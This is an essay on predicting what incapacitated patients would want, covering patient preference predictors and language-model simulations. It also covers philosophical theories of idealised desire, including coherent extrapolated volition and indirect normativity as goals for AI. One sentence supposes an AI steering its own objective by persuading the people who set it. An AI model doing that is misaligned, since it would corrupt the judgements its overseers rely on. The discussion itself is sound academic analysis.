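A surrogate may also predict the wrong answer because the patient has changed her mind. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies in which 5,711 patients answered the same questions at least twice. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed an answer. Earlier reviews had found more stability. One of them, cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, found that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences.

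The earlier reviews relied on studies that asked only twice, and the number of times researchers ask matters a great deal. Among the better studies in the new review, each extra round of questions went with about 7 percentage points more patients who had changed. Some of this could be noise. Suppose that a patient's preference never changes, but she gives the wrong answer one time in ten because she is tired or misreads the question. The chance that her answers differ at least once is

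asked twice: 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18

asked seven times: 1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.52

So a study that asked patients seven times could report that half had changed their minds when none had. Noise probably doesn't explain all the changes, because several studies linked them to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. Some wishes also seem steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80 per cent kept the same view of how important it was to be comfortable, stay independent or support those close to them, but only 61 per cent kept the same view of how important it was to extend their lives. The decision about Ruth's ventilator depends on that last wish.

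If a patient's answers in March match her answers in September 80 per cent of the time, anyone who predicts the September answers from evidence available in March will struggle to beat 80 per cent, unless they can also foresee her changes of mind. A daughter who is right 68 per cent of the time therefore seems less careless when her accuracy is compared with 80 per cent instead of 100.

### Three predictions about Ruth

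Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 earlier patients of Ruth's age, sex, religion and diagnosis, 300 of whom accepted a ventilator. Ruth has refused one twice. Her daughter has a box of Ruth's letters, in which Ruth often worries about medical bills and describes a neighbour who sold his house after a month in intensive care. Since her last refusal, Ruth has joined an insurance scheme that would pay for everything.

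**Conditional prediction** uses the rate among similar patients:

P(accept | recorded features) = 300 / 1,000 = 0.30

Adding features makes the comparison closer. If the records included who paid, the hospital could look only at patients whose insurance covered a ventilator. But their acceptance rate still wouldn't show how becoming insured would change the choice of somebody like Ruth. People who have been insured all their lives may be richer than she is, or trust doctors more, and so accept for reasons unrelated to the bill.

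**Counterfactual prediction** starts with evidence about Ruth and has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Someone infers her probable reasons from that evidence, changes one fact while keeping everything the change doesn't affect, and works out what she would then choose.

For the first step, suppose that before opening the letters, the daughter thinks it equally likely that her mother refused because of the cost or for some other reason. If a woman who feared the cost would be nine times as likely to write such letters, the probability that Ruth refused because of the cost rises to 0.9. The fact to change is who pays. Suppose also that, of people who refused because of the cost, 80 per cent accept once somebody else pays, and the rest still refuse because they had other worries too. Anyone who refused for some other reason refuses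 again. Then

P(accept if costs are covered | evidence) = Σ P(reason | evidence) × P(accept | reason, costs set to covered)

= 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72

The sum runs over the possible reasons. The 80 per cent comes from other people, so this method also needs population data. Unlike the conditional prediction, it groups Ruth with people who share her reason, which no hospital form records, and estimates how they respond to a change.

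The estimate depends on how accurate the account of Ruth's reasons is. If the letters made fear of costs only 50 per cent likely, the estimate would fall to 40 per cent. It is above 50 per cent only when that probability is above 62.5 per cent. People are also bad at identifying their own reasons, as the volunteers showed when they defended faces they hadn't chosen. Ruth wrote the letters over several years, when nobody was asking her to justify anything, so they are probably better evidence than an explanation she gave at the bedside, but she may still have found money easier to write about than death.

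**Simulation-based prediction** asks a model of Ruth what she would choose. A programmer could train a language model further on her letters, emails and medical records, describe tonight's situation and ask whether she would accept. Because the model's answer can vary, the programmer might ask 100 times and get "accept" 45 times. This 45 per cent measures how often the model accepts. The programmer can treat it as the probability that Ruth would accept only if someone has tested similar models of other people and found that about 45 per cent of people accept when their models accept in about 45 runs out of 100.

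The model's answers might reflect the connection between Ruth's refusals and her bills, or the model might just be copying the refusals. The programmer can test this by changing one sentence of the question so that Ruth has to pay. If the model still accepts 45 times, its answers don't reflect what the letters suggest was her main reason for refusing. If it accepts only 5 times, they probably reflect something like that reason.

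| | Conditional | Counterfactual | Simulation-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | How many similar patients accepted | How likely Ruth is to accept, given her probable reasons, if her costs are covered | How often a model of Ruth accepts |
| Evidence needed | Records of many patients | Evidence of Ruth's reasons, and of how people with those reasons respond | Ruth's own records, and tests of similar models |
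| Result for Ruth | 30% | 72% | 45% |
| Likely mistake | Ruth isn't typical of her group | She had a different reason | The model repeats her past refusals or gives the most common answer |

It can be true both that 30 per cent of the patients who match Ruth's record accept and that 72 per cent of the few who share her letters and new insurance would. Her doctors should prefer the second figure if they trust how it was derived, because it uses more of what they know about her. If nobody had found the letters, 30 per cent would be a reasonable estimate.

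### A predictor built on similar patients

Ethicists proposed conditional prediction for real hospitals well before language models existed. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule that needed no information about the individual. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't want it. The rule predicted the same for every patient. In scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4 per cent of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than average.

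In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal, the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their age, education, religion, health, experiences and general values, and about which treatments they would want in various hypothetical illnesses. A statistical model would find which characteristics correlate with which treatment preferences. When a patient lost consciousness, doctors would enter her details and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

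Starke and colleagues (2025) built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in medical records, and a third that also had information on personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study, gives the partners' accuracy as about 58 per cent and reports that many of them said they didn't know. If that figure counts "don't know" as a wrong answer, the comparison is a little unfair to the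 partners, since the models always had to give an answer.

Starke and colleagues' third model makes a conditional prediction like the other two, although they call it personalized. It compares each person with others who gave similar answers about matters such as being a burden or dying alone. According to the podcast, facts such as age and sex predicted people's wishes better than those values did.

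A conditional predictor can also mistake a group's circumstances for its preferences. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to historical mistrust. Someone who won't sign an order because she fears that doctors will neglect her may not want resuscitation in her last week of life, but a model trained on these orders would predict that she does. Similarly, Ruth's refusals may only look like a wish to avoid ventilators.

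### A predictor built on one patient's records

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal objected that decisions about a patient should reflect her own values rather than what people of her age or race tend to want. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed simulating the patient with a language model trained further on material from her, such as emails, blog posts, questionnaires and earlier treatment decisions. Rid and Wendler co-wrote the paper.

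Nobody had tested the complete system by the spring of 2026. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to their critics, that they were still working on a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version in development that learns from a person's answers to scenarios. But researchers have tested parts of the idea, and the table lists these tests along with the one by Starke and colleagues. Every language-model test in the table that names its model used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

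The first is *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). The next two are by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues: *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, on cancer, and *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, on kidney transplants. The last, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), is about people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, not on their own treatment.

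| Test | People | What the predictor had | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starke and colleagues | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Demographic, medical and personal data | Up to 70.6% |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 volunteers, 5 scenarios each | Stated values and feedback from the previous scenario | 74.7% of first choices; 86.7% agreement afterwards |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 synthetic patients | 28 earlier choices | 70.5% |
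| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | 1, 3 or 5 earlier choices | 75.5%, 78.2% or 80.0% |
| *Who Gets the Kidney?* | Individual survey respondents | 20 earlier choices | Little gain for language models; 82.4% for a small network fitted to each person |

The highest figure, 86.7 per cent, is also the easiest to misunderstand. Sim and colleagues had each volunteer decide whether they would want resuscitation in a scenario, then showed them the system's recommendation and reasoning and asked whether they agreed. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases, but the recommendation matched their first choice in only 56. In the other nine, people had first chosen the opposite and agreed only after reading the system's reasons. They may have learned something from those reasons, or they may have been too polite or too unsure to object. An unconscious patient can't read the reasons and reconsider,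 so 56 out of 75 is the relevant figure. Predicting the majority's choice in each scenario would have matched 53, though that rule has an advantage because it is based on the same answers it predicts.

Cheng and colleagues generated the synthetic patients' answers by computer from patterns in real patients' answers. In the kidney study, each synthetic patient had fixed weights for factors such as waiting time and years of good kidney function, and chose by a formula closely related to the Boltzmann one. The high scores suggest that GPT-4 can infer a fixed set of weights from a handful of choices, but they aren't evidence that real patients have fixed weights. The studies of changing answers give some reason to doubt that they do.

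In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, twenty examples of a person's choices hardly helped language models predict that person's next one. The small network did well with the same twenty, so the examples contained the information and the language models failed to use it. Anyone building a simulation therefore can't assume that a model's answers depend on a person's letters just because the model was given them.

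Starke and a co-author argued that a personalised predictor might repeat the most common views in its original training text in the patient's own phrasing. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, since programmers can adjust how strongly the further training that personalises the model counts, and that only experiments will show how well this works. One experiment could train two models on people known to hold opposite views and check whether the models disagree. If they don't, the simulation is really a conditional prediction that uses the whole internet as the group of similar patients.

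Earp and colleagues also suggest that a predictor's output could include reasons for the prediction. One might be a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke, unable to communicate. A relative could check that the email exists and judge whether it fits the present case. This would be an advantage over a percentage alone, even if the email had played no part in the prediction, because the relative could use it to make her own prediction of what he would choose if he could.

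### Does an unconscious patient still have preferences?

The predictions these methods make need some fact to match, and the methods' designers describe that fact differently. Shalowitz and colleagues write that nobody can determine "what medical treatments patients want at the time they are incapacitated", which implies that patients want something at that time. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences a patient had when she was last able to decide. Both descriptions refer to the same preferences if Ruth still has them while unconscious, but if unconsciousness has ended them, only the second description refers to anything.

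The simple conditional analysis implies that Ruth has no preference, since she would say nothing if somebody asked her now. But it implies the same about everyone who is fast asleep, and people keep their preferences while they sleep. Lewis's reformed analysis is more believable. It bases her preference on whatever in her brain would, together with the question, lead her to accept or refuse. If doctors have sedated her, most of that structure is presumably still there, but the drug is stopping it from working. Her preference is then masked, like the fragility of the packed glass. If lack of oxygen has destroyed large parts of her brain, both the structure and the preference are gone, just as a glass stops being fragile when it melts.

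One could object that a sedated patient like Ruth isn't disposed to answer, only disposed to regain that disposition when the drug wears off. Ordinary speech counts against this, because people say that a sleeping Frenchwoman speaks French, and they don't mean that she will regain the language when she wakes. One could also object that the sedative is inside Ruth, but it is at least as temporary as drunkenness, which Handfield and Bird were willing to count as an internal mask. By their standard, a permanent coma would not count as a mask, even if it left much of the brain intact.

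In practice, the answer depends on the injury, and for the first few days doctors may not know how bad it is. Dementia is even harder because it can gradually remove the basis of a preference while new likes and dislikes appear.

If Ruth's preference is only masked, there is a fact about what she wants tonight, and the best way to discover it is to remove the mask. If it is safe, doctors could reduce the sedation and ask her, which would be better than any of the three predictions. If they can't, she may be able to tell them afterwards whether they were right, though Earp and colleagues caution that the illness may have changed her, so her answer on waking may differ from the one she would have given before.

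If the preference has ended, the prediction is about the past and must specify a date. Ruth may have wanted different things in March and in September, and "when last able to decide" is only one possible date. There also has to be a reason to let a preference that no longer exists govern what happens now. People already do this when they follow the wills of the dead, but a will disposes of property that its author no longer needs. A man with dementia may have said ten years ago that he would refuse antibiotics in such a state, yet now spend his afternoons contentedly in the garden. His old preference has to be weighed against his new one. Earp and colleagues accept that doctors should ask about a patient's present attitudes, which may be clues to the old preferences or deserve weight in their own right. If a patient will never again want anything, his past wishes may be the only ones to consider.

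### Whether the question has an answer

In 2007 the philosophers Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen argued that substituted judgment, as people usually state it, gives surrogates little or no guidance. Surrogates are supposed to imagine what the patient would decide if she were competent. But the standard doesn't specify how competent, or any other circumstances of her decision, and what she decides could depend on these.

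Ruth's daughter could imagine her deciding in different circumstances. Ruth might be at the kitchen table a week ago, discussing ventilators over tea, or awake tonight for ten minutes, breathless and frightened, with a doctor waiting. She might have read about how patients fare after ventilation, or know only what a hurried doctor would tell her. Suppose Ruth would accept ventilation at the kitchen table but refuse it if she woke tonight. She is able to decide in both cases, so "she would accept if she could decide" is no truer than "she would refuse if she could decide". More letters wouldn't help, because the question doesn't specify which circumstances to imagine.

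Somebody had already made the question behind the 72 per cent more precise by assuming that only the bill would change. That is a reasonable way to find out how much the bill mattered, but it doesn't show whether the fear or the tea mattered.

A defender of substituted judgment can reply by specifying the circumstances in which the patient is imagined to decide. Studies of surrogates have done this. One asked people to imagine being in a coma for months after a stroke, then to say what they would have told their doctor if asked about resuscitation. Earp and colleagues choose the patient's last period of autonomy. Either choice gives the question a definite answer, or at least a much more definite one, but it needs a justification that the phrase "what she would have decided" doesn't supply. A calm conversation at the kitchen table seems a better setting than ten frightened minutes facing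 death, because people generally trust calm decisions more. Somebody who thinks that only a person facing death knows what life is worth to her would choose the frightened ten minutes.

Another reply is that the vagueness often doesn't matter. If Ruth would refuse at the kitchen table, in the ambulance and on waking, however the doctor explained things, then her choice is clear. A surrogate or a programmer can check this by varying the imagined circumstances, as with the 20 wordings of the question about Omar's holiday. This works for patients with firm views, such as a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood transfusions all her life. But families and doctors tend to want help most when the patient might have chosen either way, and this method can't settle those cases.

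Even when the circumstances are fully specified, there might be no definite answer about what a patient would choose. Hájek's point about glasses that might or might not break applies to people too. If Ruth at the kitchen table would have had a real chance of accepting and a real chance of refusing, then it isn't true that she would have accepted, nor that she would have refused, and anyone predicting her choice could discover at most how likely each was.

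### A prediction and a decision

Suppose a predictor is right about people like Ruth 99 times out of 100 and the question is perfectly clear. Many critics would still object that Ruth hasn't decided anything. The same predictor might forecast her vote just as accurately, but nobody would let it fill in her ballot. A decision commits the person who makes it, and she can stand by it or take it back. In making it she also has to settle which of her wants to act on, and that may be much of the reason for leaving such decisions to patients. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* warns that people may mistake an algorithm's confidence for ethical authority.

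The comparison with voting has a weakness. If Ruth can't vote, her ballot can stay blank, but somebody has to decide whether to connect the ventilator. Her daughter's guess isn't Ruth's decision either, and a doctor's view of her best interests is even further from it. So the objection doesn't favour any of the alternatives over the prediction, provided that nobody describes the prediction as consent. Earp and colleagues take roughly this position, presenting their predictor as a source of information for the people who decide, normally alongside relatives and doctors.

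That is also what relatives seem to want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor but wanted to control how it was used. A major theme was that surrogates, and not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided by what was best for the patient, so even a perfect prediction of what the patient would have chosen would not have mattered to them.

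A patient can also give authority to a prediction in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive whether they would rather have a relative or a predictor decide for them. If Ruth had chosen the predictor, following its prediction would carry out her own decision, much as following her daughter's judgement would if she had chosen her daughter. Two critics of Earp and colleagues proposed using a personalised predictor to draft the directive while the patient is still well. Ruth could then read the draft, cross out what was wrong and sign the rest. The predictions she approved would become decisions, and her corrections would be the best available test of the predictor. She might also approve too readily, like the volunteers who adopted the system's view in nine cases, so it would be wise to ask for her own answer before showing her the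 draft.

Ruth signed nothing, so her doctors have only the probabilities, and these don't determine what to do. Let p be the probability that she would accept. If withholding a ventilator she would have wanted is k times as bad as imposing one she would have refused, then the doctors should connect it when

p × k > 1 − p

With the conditional estimate of 0.30, this requires k to be above about 2.3. With the counterfactual estimate of 0.72, any k above about 0.39 is enough. Many people would put k well above 2.3, since doctors can disconnect a ventilator next week but can't bring Ruth back. At those values, both estimates lead to the same treatment tonight. Someone who dreads a long death on a machine might put k below 0.39. Presumably k should also be Ruth's own, and her letters about bills may give very little evidence of it.

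## What a fully informed self would want

A perfect prediction of Ruth's choice would reproduce her mistakes. If she had refused ventilators because she wrongly believed that nobody with damaged lungs ever comes off one, following the prediction would mean refusing one for her again tonight. Many philosophers have therefore defined what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew better. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. One of its examples is a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach.

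### What we are disposed to value

In 1989 David Lewis, Michael Smith and Mark Johnston each wrote a paper for a symposium called *Dispositional Theories of Value*. On Lewis's account, values are roughly what we are disposed to value. More precisely:

x is a value ⇔ we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value x

Lewis takes valuing something to be wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes she could quit wants cigarettes without valuing them. He counts conditions as ideal when people have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. This requires more than facts, because someone could know every survival statistic about ventilators and still be unable to picture waking up on one. The "we" in his theory might include everybody, but if people's dispositions differ, Lewis accepts that something may be a value for some and not for others. In *Relativist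 Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for theories of this kind.

Smith's paper on moral rightness starts from three claims that all seem true: to judge an act right is to believe something, anyone who makes that judgement has some motive to act on it unless she is irrational, and a motive always includes a desire. But beliefs and desires are different states, so it is hard to see how having one could guarantee having the other. A dispositional theory offers a way to reconcile these claims. If believing that an act is right means believing that one would want to do it under suitable conditions, then a rational person who believes this will tend to want to do it.

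Smith expects more agreement than Lewis does. The people of Leningrad loved their city, but a Berliner who didn't love it was making no mistake, since he had grown up somewhere else. Smith argues that people can't think of justice this way. When they disapprove of someone who cares only for himself, they assume that he is missing a reason any rational creature would recognise. Smith allows that there may be no such reasons. Preferences for detergent or pizza are more like love of Leningrad, so the designers of a system that learns them needn't assume that every rational creature would share them.

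Johnston connects values directly to reasons, holding that something is a value when substantive reason supports valuing it. This excludes anything people come to value only because a vivid exercise of imagination has depressed them. The account is less helpful to a designer, who can observe what people come to value but would need another way to find out what reason supports.

### The squash player

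The philosopher Gary Watson described a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Suppose what is good for him is whatever he would do if he were calm and fully informed. His calm self would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry player walks over, he may well hit his opponent, so he should stay away.

Say that a handshake is worth 1, staying away 0 and hitting the opponent −20, and let q be the probability that the player loses control when he gets there. Then

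value of walking over = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−20) = 1 − 21q

The calm and angry selves can agree on what each outcome is worth and still have different best options, because q differs between them. For the calm self, q is 0 and walking over is worth 1. If q is 0.3 for the angry player, walking over is worth −5.3 to him. He should go only if q is below 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

In 1978 Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fallacy is to define something by what would happen under a condition, while ignoring that the condition might affect whether the thing defined is present. Muehlhauser and Williamson give a milder case. Someone who wants to go to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of him would not want to look it up, because he would already know.

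The usual remedy is to ask what the ideal self would want the actual person to do. Smith later called the two approaches the example model and the advice model:

example: A is good for him ⇔ if he were calm and fully informed, he would do A

advice: A is good for him ⇔ if he were calm and fully informed, he would want his actual self to do A

Peter Railton had already taken the second approach in 1986. He identified a person's good with what that person would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full, vivid information and without errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, whether or not he was thirsty himself. Similarly, the calm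 squash player would tell the angry one to go straight to the changing room.

The example model fails for much the same reason as a test on the electro-fink. Touching the dead wire makes it live, and calming the player removes the anger that made it wise to stay away. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Martin's wire as a special case of Shope's fallacy. But Lewis's repair for finks, which holds the glass's structure fixed, doesn't work here because the player can't become calm and keep his rage. The advice model leaves the player as he is and changes only the judge, just as an engineer might check that a wire is dead by inspecting the circuit instead of touching it. The judge still has to know q, which depends on how the actual player is disposed to behave.

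The advice model also has gaps. Sleep is good for an insomniac, but wanting it keeps him awake, so an advisor might want him not to want it. The advisor can avoid this problem by considering what the person should get instead of what he should want. It is harder to explain how the advice could reach him. If the advisor tells the film-goer that the film starts at eight, he no longer needs to look it up. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an advisor can't reasonably want a person to have a desire unless there is some rational way for that person to acquire it. The advisor's recommendations are therefore limited by how much information it could reliably convey, which the definition doesn't specify.

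### One advisor for every life

The squash player may also wonder whether to turn professional or to give up competition and live in a monastery. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that full information can't settle questions like this. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson's summary, his reasons are that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias.

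To see how the order might matter, let a be the weight the player gives to ambition, from 0 to 1, and suppose he would turn professional if a is above a half. It starts at 0.5. A year on the professional circuit moves it halfway to 1, and a year in the monastery moves it halfway to 0:

circuit, then monastery: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

monastery, then circuit: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

Both versions of him have had the same two experiences, but one chooses the monastery and the other the circuit.

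The advisor could avoid this by forgetting each life before starting the next, then recovering all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the advisor could misjudge lives it remembers perfectly. He also objects that the procedure might drive the advisor mad. Stipulating that the advisor stays sane may not help, because a mind that could survive all this may be too unlike the player's to set the standard for his good.

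Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. Suppose someone upsets her friends by pointing out all their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to appreciate how the friends feel, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her, just as a person who hates chocolate may not care that an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to order chocolate pie. Rosati also doubts that a fully informed advisor is possible. It would have to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention and a life of stubborn insensitivity, and an advisor adaptable enough to do that would have no personality of its own to make it prefer either.

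Norlin replies that these arguments work only against accounts on which the advisor knows everything about the options. One could instead limit the advisor to what the person is capable of knowing. This would keep the advisor more like the person, but in Rosati's example, an advisor without empathy might never see why the friends have stopped calling.

Rosati also complains that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, when she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) answers that her ideals are among her motives. If the squash player wishes he weren't a man who wants to hit people, his advisor inherits that wish along with his temper. This is a good answer for people who have such ideals, but it doesn't help with a person who is content with his temper.

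David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks value depends on our desires should idealise them at all. He used a comparison with a watch, which the forum post *Against utilitarianism* refers to. It makes sense to trust a watch that works properly because there is a correct time for it to show. But if nothing is good for a person apart from what she wants, there seems to be no correct answer for her better-informed desires to match. The bleach example suggests a partial reply. The man already wants water, and information about the glass helps him get it. That justifies correcting his beliefs about his options, but not giving him new tastes. The philosopher Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have missed how different its roles can be.

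### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to build a goal for AI from these ideas is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known. He then extends the idea to humanity, describing what people would wish for if they were changed in four ways.

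| Phrase in the definition | What changes | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | People have true beliefs in place of false ones | Fred asks for box B |
| "thought faster" | They have more time and more brainpower | After another week's thought, you would see how to reach a banana with three ropes and a teddy bear |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | They have the character they would like to have | Without his hatred of Steve, Fred would be horrified that he had wanted to kill him |
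| "had grown up farther together" | They go on influencing one another as they develop | Nobody makes these decisions alone in a padded cell |

The remaining clauses concern how to use the result. The AI should act where its predictions converge and people's wishes agree, and each person's volition should include only the desires she would want included. The AI should predict what code these altered people would want it to run, rather than how they would run the world in detail. Yudkowsky calls his proposal an "initial dynamic" because humanity's volition might replace it.

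He describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to you now. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when you might not want the banana if you got it but might complain if you didn't. This is also a fink, because getting the banana removes the desire for it.

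Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the end of the same section, he had decided that rules like these might not belong in the initial dynamic, because they could make the dynamic too hard to replace.

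The proposal draws on both the example model and the advice model. Fred's better-informed self serves as an example, since he just picks box B. This works because knowing where the diamond is doesn't change which box is best for Fred. It wouldn't work with Steve, because a Fred without hatred might happily share a house with him, but the actual Fred shouldn't. Elsewhere Yudkowsky imagines our future selves as advisors who warn us that we are going to regret something. Because they decide only on the AI's code, they can take the real Fred's temper into account, provided that the AI tells them about it and they still care.

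### Indirect normativity

Coherent extrapolated volition is one example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Instead of listing values for an AI, the designers refer it to what someone would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea with a function:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealised process of reflection

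The AI then takes the action a that maximises the expected value of U(w), given do(a).

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the idealised process precise. He imagines recording enough about one person's brain to define mathematically how that person would go on thinking. The definition places the person in a simple virtual environment with a computer of practically unlimited power. The person can reflect there for as long as necessary, simulate other people and get their help, and finally write down a utility function. The AI's goal is to maximise that function. The AI would never have to run the simulation, which would be far too large, because it could reason about what the person would probably write.

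| | Who judges | How they differ from actual people | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | People with similar dispositions | They have imagined the thing as fully as possible | Whether to value it |
| Railton | One person | He has full, vivid information and reasons without error | What his actual self should want |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity | They know more, think faster, are more as they wish to be, and have developed further together | What code the AI should run |
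| Christiano | One simulated person, with any help that person creates | The person has practically unlimited time and computing power | How good each possible world would be |

Christiano's definition has an advantage over one that refers to what people will say later, because the AI can't change the answer by persuading anyone. It has no equivalent of forging the note in the envelope. The judge is also an advisor who evaluates the real world from outside. But Rosati's objection applies fully, since someone who has spent a million years with a vast computer may have little in common with the person in the recording. Stuart Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals change very little by comparison.

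Christiano presented his proposal as the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restriction. He didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Do the philosophers' objections carry over?

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that objections that would defeat Railton's account need not defeat Yudkowsky's. A definition of what is good for a person has to give a plausible answer in every case, but extrapolating someone's volition is a way for an AI to find out what is good for her, and it can be useful without being perfect. One commenter on their article thought they demanded too much of definitions, since a good theory of heaps of sand should be vague about borderline heaps.

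Their distinction helps, but a method can discover the right answer only if there is one independent of the method. Yudkowsky himself writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". If the extrapolation determines what the right answer is, the objections to defining value by extrapolation apply to him too.

Sobel also objects that there are too many advisors. A person's outlook changes over time, so her ideal self at forty may disagree with her ideal self at sixty. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, an idea from Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of the person that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. Members wouldn't need amnesia because none of them would have to live every life.

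The squash player's parliament would include both the monk and the professional. It would reach a decision, but that decision would depend partly on the voting rule. If the members ranked three careers as the hiring committee ranked Smith, Jones and Brown, each career would lose a pairwise vote to one of the others. Members might also vote for whatever made the actual player most like themselves, as another commenter warned. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that if most of his possible lives would drive him insane and members were chosen at random, most members could be insane. Accurate simulations of the members might also be beings with moral claims of their own.

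Sobel's last objection is that an ideal self, having known perfection, might judge the actual person better off dead. In the comments, Yudkowsky traced this to people's tendency to judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, with losses counting about twice as much. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 20, the ideal self's life 100 and death 0. To the ideal self, the ordinary life is a loss of 80, which counts double and scores −160. That is worse than death if death stays at 0, but better if death is also measured as a loss from 100, which scores −200. An advisor that compares 20 with 0 directly would never recommend death here. Yudkowsky expects any workable extrapolation to correct for judging by gains and losses, because it already makes people's preferences inconsistent.

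He also rejects the idea that an advisor must feel each life from the inside. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want that craving to count in his volition as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge the addicted life by his present values. This removes the need for amnesia, but those values may bias him against the monastery as much as against heroin. To use them, the AI must also separate what he wants from his beliefs and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't determine how to separate them.

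### Different idealisations, different answers

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) is at first somewhat sympathetic to the view that a person should value what an idealised version of themselves would value, but he names three problems with it. The first is indeterminacy, since different ways of idealising a person may produce selves who want different things. The second is circularity, since the person could ask an idealised self which way is best but would first have to choose which self to ask. The third is passivity, since someone who keeps waiting to learn what an ideal self would want avoids decisions that only they can make.

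One of the selves Joe Carlsmith imagines has grown into a mind the size of a galaxy and wants a world that the present Carlsmith can't understand. The alternative is a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Carlsmith can see the appeal of the puppies, and it isn't obvious why he should give them up because the galaxy-sized self would.

A natural reply is to idealise in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it. The first few are easy, such as getting some sleep and finding out what is in the glass. Idealising this way makes him less likely to become something he would now find alien, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. The squash player might willingly take every step on either of his two routes and still finish at 0.375 on one and 0.625 on the other.

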